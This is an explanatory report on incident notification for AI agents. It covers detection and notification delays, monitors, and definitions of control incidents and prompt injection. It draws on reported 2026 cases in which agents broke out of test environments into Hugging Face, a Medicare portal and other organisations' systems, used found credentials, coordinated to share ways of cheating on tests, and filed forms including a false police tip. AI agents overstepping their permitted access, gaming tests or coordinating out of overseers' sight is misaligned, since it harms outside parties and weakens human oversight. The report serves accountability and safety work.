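# Real-time notification when deployed AI agents behave unexpectedly

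## What a notification protocol does and who takes part

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages. Sometimes an agent does something nobody told it to do, and this affects people outside the company that runs it. A notification protocol is a procedure, agreed beforehand, for telling those people, and usually a government and other AI companies, while they can still act.

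Real-time notification for AI agents is a new subject because agents are new. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's text, but an agent acts without that person in between. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, classes payments, data deletions and sent messages as irreversible in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Agents also work through more steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's task, which it can often finish in an exchange or two, from an agent's goal, which takes many steps to pursue. When an agent goes wrong, the failure is therefore a whole sequence of actions rather than one bad answer. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its counterparts in four other countries described agents as increasingly part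 of "mission-critical environments", where such failures matter.

Better testing before release would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) invokes normal accident theory, the idea that sufficiently complex systems will eventually fail badly however carefully people run them. If that holds for AI, someone will eventually have to report a serious failure, and it helps to know in advance whom to contact.

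An "SI agent" in a US federal document is an AI agent. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order keeps the old legal definition, and agencies have followed the order unevenly, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

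### Who takes part

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. A freight broker runs an agent to remove duplicate bookings from its own system. The agent finds a carrier's password in an old email and uses it to log in to the carrier's booking system, which the broker never meant it to access. There it cancels forty bookings that look like duplicates, including one for a delivery of dialysis supplies to a clinic.

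The broker is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. Sometimes one company is both, as when an AI lab tests its own model. Here they are separate companies, and the broker holds the record of what the agent did while the developer has the expertise to work out why. It is unclear which of them is responsible for notifying the clinic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. The bulletin that followed, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, a broker and a developer would do well to settle this in their contract.

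The clinic and the carrier are affected parties, meaning anyone outside the operator whose systems, money, safety or rights the agent's action touched. The clinic has never dealt with the broker or the developer. It has no account with either, has accepted no terms of service, and has no reason to suspect that an AI cancelled anything. This kind of harm can happen without a break-in. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, lists unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery among uninstructed actions.

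This arrangement of source and victim differs from the one in computer security, where, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, reporting assumes that an attacker exploits a weakness and harms the system's operator. A harmed operator has every reason to find out what happened, but the broker has not been harmed. Its duplicates are gone and the agent has reported success, so the first person to notice a problem will probably be a nurse who finds an empty shelf.

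For this reason information has to flow inwards as well as outwards, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Some evidence suggests that people would use these channels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults rather than agents overstepping their limits, so the figure is only suggestive. The people who reported them also knew which service they were using, whereas the nurse does not.

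A peer company is another developer, whose models or test environments may have the same weakness, so it has good reason to be notified of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. This prompted Anthropic, a rival lab, to search its own records, where it found three incidents that it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, described the agreement as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety, so an incident such as forty cancelled bookings would probably fall outside it. The Institute also found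 the details of the agreement's use unclear.

The last participant is the government recipient, an agency that receives notices on the public's behalf and can warn others. In the United States this role is still being defined. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for labs to flag incidents to federal officials. A government can also be an affected party. When Anthropic's models acted on public agencies' websites without instruction, the company notified each agency and separately briefed the White House, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). The two messages differ because an affected agency needs to know which records to check, while the White House needs to know whether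 the same thing could happen elsewhere.

### Six questions to settle beforehand

A protocol amounts to an agreed answer to six questions.

1. What counts? Cancelling a stranger's delivery surely does. A failed attempt to log in to the carrier's system might.
2. How does the operator find out? The possibilities include a monitor (software, often itself an AI model, that reviews agents' actions and flags suspicious ones), an engineer reading logs, and a complaint from outside.
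3. When must the operator tell someone? The answer has to say how much evidence and how much harm are enough, and how many hours the operator then has.
4. Whom does it tell? For the broker that means at least the carrier and the clinic, and the developer if the model itself may be at fault.
5. By what channel? A general enquiries address that nobody reads at weekends is a poor one for a clinic that runs on Sundays.
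6. What does the recipient then do? The carrier might restore the bookings and change the password. A government agency might warn other carriers.

The answers have to exist before the event because each takes time to work out, and because afterwards the operator has reasons to answer slowly. NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to a set of answers for the sender, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. But the practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents, so a freight broker that deploys one might never read them.

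### Notices and reports

The first message to the clinic can be very short: "An agent of ours cancelled your delivery for 9 March. We don't yet know why. Please check your other orders and ring this number." A first notice like this is meant to get someone to act. It goes out before anyone has settled the facts, so parts of it may turn out to be wrong.

A follow-up report corrects and completes it. EU cybersecurity law already works in stages like this: *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* sets out the sequence in the NIS2 directive, which runs from an early warning within 24 hours to a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month.<br>

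The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, has the same first two stages, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that its time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. For AI incidents, Sidhu and colleagues propose that senders label each report as initial, follow-up or final, and mark each entry in it as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body would give the first report an identifier that later reports can cite. Marking the entries seems especially useful, since it lets an operator send a guess without presenting it as a finding.

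Keeping the two documents separate also makes legal review less likely to delay the first notice. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which could interest a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Lawyers will want to review such a report carefully. The first notice can leave out nearly all of that information, so they have much less to review.

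Periodic safety reports and public incident databases are often discussed alongside notification protocols but serve different purposes. The reports describe how a company's models behave in general. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "system card" with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, and treats its accounts of particular incidents as separate from both. The databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), collect cases from press coverage, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Researchers use them to look for patterns across many events. Both kinds of publication are useful, but a company can publish excellent risk reports and still have no way to alert a dialysis clinic promptly.

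### Two delays

Every incident has at least four timestamps: the agent's action, the operator's detection of it, the first notice and public disclosure. The detection delay is the time from action to detection. The notification delay is the time from detection until a given recipient is notified, and it can differ between recipients. Hoefer separates these delays in a real case from 2026, in which a model sent police a false tip in July, the developer detected it in late September and the police were notified in early October.

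Suppose a rule requires the broker in this invented case to notify affected parties within 24 hours of discovery.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels the bookings | Monday 2 March, 09:00 | none |
| The clinic's delivery fails to arrive | Monday 9 March | 7 days |
| An engineer at the broker finds the cancellations in a log | Monday 4 May, 09:00 | 63 days |
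| The broker sends the clinic a first notice | Tuesday 5 May, 08:00 | 63 days and 23 hours |
| The broker publishes an account | Monday 1 June | 91 days |

The broker has complied with the rule, with an hour to spare, but the notice is useless. Tightening the deadline from 24 hours to one would bring the notice forward by 22 hours, still eight weeks after the delivery failed to arrive. Suppose instead that a monitor flags the cancellations within ten minutes, but the broker waits three days to tell the clinic, clearly breaking the rule. The clinic hears on Thursday 5 March and has four days to reorder, so this notice helps it far more than the one that met the deadline.

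Counting from discovery is sensible because nobody can report what they don't know about. But such a deadline gives an operator no reason to look for problems, and a slight reason not to, so it needs to be paired with a requirement on detection. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that operators minimise their mean time to detection and set targets for it based on the system's risk. Partnership on AI goes further and wants automated monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting or pass the case to a person, though it warns that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agents.

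The delays are harder to measure than the table suggests. The European Commission's draft reporting template has fields for the start, end and detection dates of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. If a monitor flags the cancellations on 2 March and nobody opens the alert until 4 May, an operator could defend either day as the detection date, and the choice moves the 24-hour deadline by two months. Recording both times would remove the temptation to choose the later one. An agent's work may also run across several systems at once, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that their clocks may disagree. This hardly matters over nine weeks, but it could matter a good deal when investigators are trying to put ten minutes of activity in order.

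### Why many copies of one model make speed matter

Many copies of a model run at once with the same weaknesses, so a fault can recur in many places, whereas a human clerk who misreads a booking system causes trouble in one office. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of sessions, and the model runs *n* sessions a day, then a detection delay of *D* days allows about *p* × *n* × *D* occurrences before anyone knows. A fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions of a model that runs 20 million sessions a day (again, invented numbers) would occur 200 times a day, or 12,600 times over the 63 days of the example.

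If those are spread over 5,000 operators, each operator will see two or three in nine weeks, which will look like a fluke. Sidhu and colleagues make the more general point that the signals of an incident are scattered across companies and no single company can see them all. This is also the best argument for operators to tell the developer about small oddities, even those that hurt nobody. The developer is best placed to add them up, and where it hosts the model itself, it can often change every copy at once. Operators running downloaded copies would have to make the change themselves, so they need a notice too.

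Deployed agents can produce too many logs for people to read by hand. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of Anthropic's models' activity. The company ran it after an earlier search had missed a January 2026 incident, which was discovered only in August. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. The search found nothing else as serious. It shows that software can search logs in such quantities, but because it covered old records, it doesn't show how well software would do this while the agents are still running.

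Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fault that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many. For notification, the answer probably depends on who is being notified. A government agency needs a single notice that a model has a fault, with an estimate of how often it occurs, while each clinic needs to hear about its own delivery.

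## How notification went in the incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their agents had acted on other organisations' systems without permission. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta made a similar admission. The companies have published dates for several of these cases, so we can measure the detection and notification delays. Most of the dates come from the company at fault and should be treated with some caution. The Australian case is the best documented because the government there released its own emails and text messages.

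### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no open access to the internet. Instead of solving the exercises they were given, many of the agents went looking for the answers. They got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems that serve Hugging Face's users. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had traded messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

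Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and on 16 July it announced a breach that it attributed to an autonomous AI agent (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the next few days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the breach. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) points out that this reply is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack.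 OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Smalley and Greig (2026) write in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. By OpenAI's own timeline, this is a little unfair, because the company didn't know about its role for four of those days and moved quickly once it did.

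The more serious delay came earlier, inside OpenAI. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching off-limits parts of the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software to the agents. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were messaging one another or why it mattered. It concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

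Most of those signals called for notifying someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop the tests, but not yet anyone outside the company. But Hugging Face was arguably due a notice as early as May. On 26 May, other agents doing unrelated research used Hugging Face users' access tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. It does not say when it discovered the May activity, so the notification delay is unknown.

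OpenAI did notify one outside company promptly. On 6 July, the day after responders found the compromised server, it reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Security teams have reported bugs to software makers for decades, which probably explains the speed. They had no similar routine for reporting misbehavior by their own agents.

The independent evidence on this case is mostly about the agents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to understand what the models had done. The dates when people informed one another come mainly from OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's public announcement.

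### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and broke into a portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement. The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and the company has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

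OpenAI discovered this only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier training and testing. Nearly 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline, make it possible to follow the notice from there almost hour by hour (Australian time):

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
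- On 10 September at 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody opened the email that day.
- On 11 September at 2:12 p.m., the agency's security team found the email in its daily sweep of the inbox.
- On 14 September, after a weekend, staff began checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on 15 September.
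- Nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach.
- On 22 September, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.
- On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.

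The inbox accounted for only about a day and a half of the delay, though it has drawn most of the criticism. OpenAI had already held the information for four weeks, and Services Australia took eleven days after reading the email to contact the company. The way OpenAI presented the news may have contributed to the eleven-day delay. Like an outside researcher, it wrote about a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to the inbox for such reports. Services Australia treated it as a vulnerability report and began checking that the flaw existed. The more urgent fact was that an agent had already used the flaw, and OpenAI could have told the agency this by telephone in August.

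OpenAI had at least one other chance to raise the breach, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Marles said Altman did not mention it. Altman may not have known about it.

OpenAI said it held off because it wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company wrote that it "should have handled our response better" and apologised. According to Smalley and Greig, it also accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

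The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the statement that Gibson reproduces listed credentials among the data the model had retrieved. The same error would have been easier to excuse in an early notice, and the agency could have started changing passwords in August.

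OpenAI's review found activity at three more Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI judged that the activity at the institute did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access" (quoted by Smalley and Greig). Agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. On 2 October the company disclosed a hack of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

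### The German wiki

OpenAI handled a third case differently because it classified it differently. Earlier in 2026, its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they used as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. Reuters made this public in early September. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to the Reuters reporting in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI did not give the date it found out in its public response (Fortune, 2026).

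The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI distinguished the two incidents. OpenAI said it considered the wiki incident an instance of misalignment (a model failing to follow human intentions), like others it had already published. It handled the Hugging Face incident under an ordinary security playbook, which comes with an expectation of telling the victim. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is a reasonable complaint, but a company can write to a website's owner without one. It is unknown whether or when OpenAI wrote to the wiki's owner.

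### Tests run by an outside firm

The next two cases both involve Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI labs. In its tests, models that were supposed to attack invented targets reached real ones.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular and the organisations on Monday 27 July. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, only two of the organisations had been reachable, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test machines online. It acknowledged that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal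 the problem sooner.

PyPI, a public library of Python software, reacted much faster to part of one incident. Its automatic security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems. The removal limited the damage, but the affected security company could not have learned from it that an Anthropic model now held its credentials.

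The fourth case, the January incident that the July review missed, also arose in a test built by Irregular. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Google's case came to light last. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, apparently treating them as within the test's scope. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months late, and only when the Journal asked for comment. The Journal's story ran on 18 September, so that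 delay suggests that Google knew by late July, around when Anthropic alerted Irregular to its own cases. One discovery may have led to the other. It is unknown when the three companies found out.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of incidents that involved no hacking contest. In one, a model was practising on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed one visa application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Hoefer notes that Anthropic reported the matter to the government itself. It is not known when Anthropic discovered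 the applications.

In the other incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

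The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did no harm only because the spam filter happened to catch the tip. If a detective had taken it seriously, ten weeks would have been ample time to question the wrong person.

### Where the time went

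All dates in the table are from 2026. For Hugging Face, the discovery date is the day OpenAI linked the breach to its agents, one day after the alert.

| Case | Agent's action | Operator's discovery | Notice to affected party | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Under a day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 55 days | About 29 days |
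| OpenAI: German wiki | Unknown | Unknown; weeks before early September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown; perhaps late July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two; third unknown | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days for two |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Unknown | 6 to 8 months | Unknown |
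| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unknown | Unknown; by 9 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 to 11 weeks | Under 3 weeks |

In each of the four cases with figures for both delays, detection took longer than notification. For the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, it took about thirty times longer. The Medicare case is the only one in which a slow decision to notify added weeks, and even there about two thirds of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew.

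These figures probably understate the delays, because the table leaves out incidents that the companies have still not found, and those have the longest delays. Gaps in the table also make it risky to compare companies. Google's row is nearly empty because little about the timing is public, which is not evidence of either a good or a bad record.

Routine monitoring found few of these incidents. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from a live monitoring tool, but searches of old records turned up the Medicare breach and Anthropic's first four cases. Hugging Face's announcement prompted much of that searching, since it led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to look. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, the other victims might have waited much longer for notice. Peer companies therefore played a larger part in detection in 2026 than the usual picture of one sender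 notifying one victim would suggest.

Late detection also allowed incidents to recur. The model filed one visa application in May, and catching it then could have prevented the nineteen in August. OpenAI's timeline has the same pattern, with the message board sighted in May and a break-in through a similar collaboration in July.

The incidents are harder to count than to time, because the total depends on whether one counts runs, agents or victims. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to its three incidents. At Hugging Face, some 700 agents produced what everyone treats as one incident. A total for the year could therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, and it is of little use unless it specifies what was counted.

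### Who knew first

Hugging Face is the only affected party known to have discovered the harm before the company responsible told it. Services Australia had not noticed its breach, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for over two months with no way of knowing that a model had written it. It is unclear whether the State Department, the wiki's owner or Google's three companies discovered the harm before they were told.

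One in five comes from a small and lopsided sample, but it supports the worry about the clinic in the invented example. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and hundreds of agents were attacking it. A victim with fewer specialists, facing one inconspicuous agent, is less likely to find out without being told.

The public usually heard from someone other than the developer. Hugging Face announced its own breach, the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach, and journalists revealed the wiki and Gemini cases. Anthropic published its own cases, but weeks or months after they happened. A company may have good reasons to tell the victim before the public. In the Australian case, tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might disclose the breach before the government was ready.

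### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI's technical report includes a plan for handling misaligned behaviour within the company's existing incident response process. OpenAI says it will define triggers for escalating cases by severity and a procedure for acting on warnings from monitors and employees. It also says it will specify which teams must take part and who may decide to pause an activity or notify affected parties "where appropriate".

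This fits what went wrong in May and June. An alert fired on 27 June and people investigated it, but they had no rule that agents coordinating across tests was serious enough to stop the work, and nobody whose job was to apply one. The plan is weaker on outside notification. It sets no time limit for telling a victim, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves open the same judgment that OpenAI got wrong over Medicare.

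For Australia, OpenAI added funding for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI also said its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. That may well be true, but it is easier to show that a monitor catches a known incident than that it will catch the next one. In September, OpenAI also promised a general framework for disclosing unexpected behaviour.

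Some of the notification was voluntary. Arnold and Llerena argue that US state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The White House has since demanded immediate disclosure.

### How far this applies to agents in customers' hands

Nearly all of these cases happened in testing, training or other internal use, often with safeguards switched off so that researchers could see what a model was capable of. The rate of incidents is therefore weak evidence about agents that customers run. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions at Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released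 models would have blocked the behaviour in its three July cases.

These are the companies' own assessments of a narrow set of hacking tasks. Even if they hold generally, a fault that is a hundred times rarer per session in customer use can still occur more often in total, because customers run far more sessions than testers do. The visa applications and the police tip also resemble ordinary commercial work more closely than the hacking tests do. People buy agents for jobs like filling in web forms, and neither case required special hacking skill.

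The delays probably carry over to agents run by customers better than the rates do. In every case, the developer was running the agent itself or had hired the firm that was. It could stop the work and search the records without asking a customer's permission, yet it still took weeks or months to find most of the incidents. When a freight broker runs the agent, the broker has the records and the developer has the expertise, which could easily make detection slower. But a customer who depends on the result may notice a strange booking sooner than a researcher notices one odd run among thousands.

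OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and Anthropic did so for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. A broker whose agent books deliveries online can't do this for long without giving up the agent, so it has to rely on detecting problems quickly and telling people about them.

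## Classifying what the agent did

OpenAI handled Hugging Face and the German wiki differently, which shows that how an operator classifies an event affects who hears about it. To decide whom to notify, the operator has to classify the event quickly, ideally within an hour of someone opening the alert, when it has some logs but no explanation.

### The key practices and their definitions

The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026 give the United States the beginnings of an official vocabulary. The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where labs test models.

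Its central term is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. The limit can be explicit or implicit. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the operator. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't become one.

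In the hypothetical example, a freight broker's agent used a carrier's password that it found in an old email. That would be a control incident even if the agent had cancelled nothing, because it breached a limit that the broker plainly intended. The classification would be less clear if the login had failed. No security measure would have been bypassed, which suggests a near-miss, but trying someone else's password arguably breaches the broker's implicit policy whether or not it works. The definition doesn't resolve this because it doesn't specify what makes an action "significant".

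An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An attacker can direct an agent by prompt injection, planting text in an email or webpage that the agent obeys as if its user had written it. An attacker can also tamper with the model so that it misbehaves on a hidden cue. The agencies count actions caused by either method as instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. If the old email had contained hidden text telling the agent to cancel forty bookings, the broker would have had a security incident rather than a control incident.

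This rule matters because an attack involves an attacker to stop, which security teams have procedures for, while an agent that oversteps by itself may have a fault that every copy of the model shares. Applying the rule takes evidence, though. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data without the user doing anything. The researchers who found the flaw knew where to look for the instructions, but an engineer who starts from the fact that an agent cancelled forty bookings has to search everything it read.

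Some cases will be mixed, such as when an injected prompt asks for one file and the agent guesses a password to get it. The word "primary" leaves room for judgment in these cases. The clinic needs its dialysis supplies either way, so the broker shouldn't delay its notice while engineers look for an attacker.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines roughly as something that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security laws or policies. An AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by the harm or threat to a system or information. One event can be both, as it is here for the broker, which has had a control incident, and the carrier, which has had a cybersecurity incident. Each may need to notify different people. A false tip sent through a public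 police form is a control incident with no obvious break-in.

This vocabulary is still new. At NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories: "AI under attack", which included prompt injection and model theft, and "AI-induced incidents", which covered harm from misuse or malfunction. An agent that exceeded its limits but hurt nobody would have fitted neither category, though the October definition covers it. NIST still lists an update of its general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response as future work, so security teams that rely on them may not know the new terms.

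### What other schemes sort on

Most older schemes sort events by harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, give the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
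- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's definition of an AI incident counts financial harm as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near-miss. The OECD also defines "serious" versions of both terms and uses "disaster" for an event that may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* likewise defines incidents by their effects.

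These definitions suit public statistics and law because harm is what most people care about, but they suit early warning less well. On 2 March the broker's cancellations had lost the carrier some business, but they were only a hazard to patients until the delivery failed to arrive a week later. The clinic needed to hear during that week. An operator could give notice of hazards too, but the OECD's hazards include weaknesses in a system's design, training and operating context, some of which last for years. People who received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them.

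The OECD has also published a standard form, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It has 29 criteria, reduced from 88 candidates, and seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date is optional, so a report that satisfies the form may not let its reader work out either delay. The system's name and version are also optional, so the reader may not be able to check whether their own agents run on the same model. None of the 29 criteria covers whether anyone instructed the action or can undo it.

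Public databases have even less information to work with. The AI Incident Database uses one taxonomy of harms, with 70 criteria, and another of goals, methods and failures, with 18. The second, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), relies on experts to infer the likely cause of a failure. Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often learn which technology it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed. The OECD's monitor groups press reports by theme, and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) uses 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. These themes help researchers see what the press covers, but they don't help a broker decide whom to contact.

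Ezell and colleagues sort by cause instead, and they write specifically about agents. They look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how someone built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had. The broker's agent had a password lying in its inbox and no technical barrier to using it.
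- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or act correctly. The broker's agent may have misunderstood whose bookings it was looking at.

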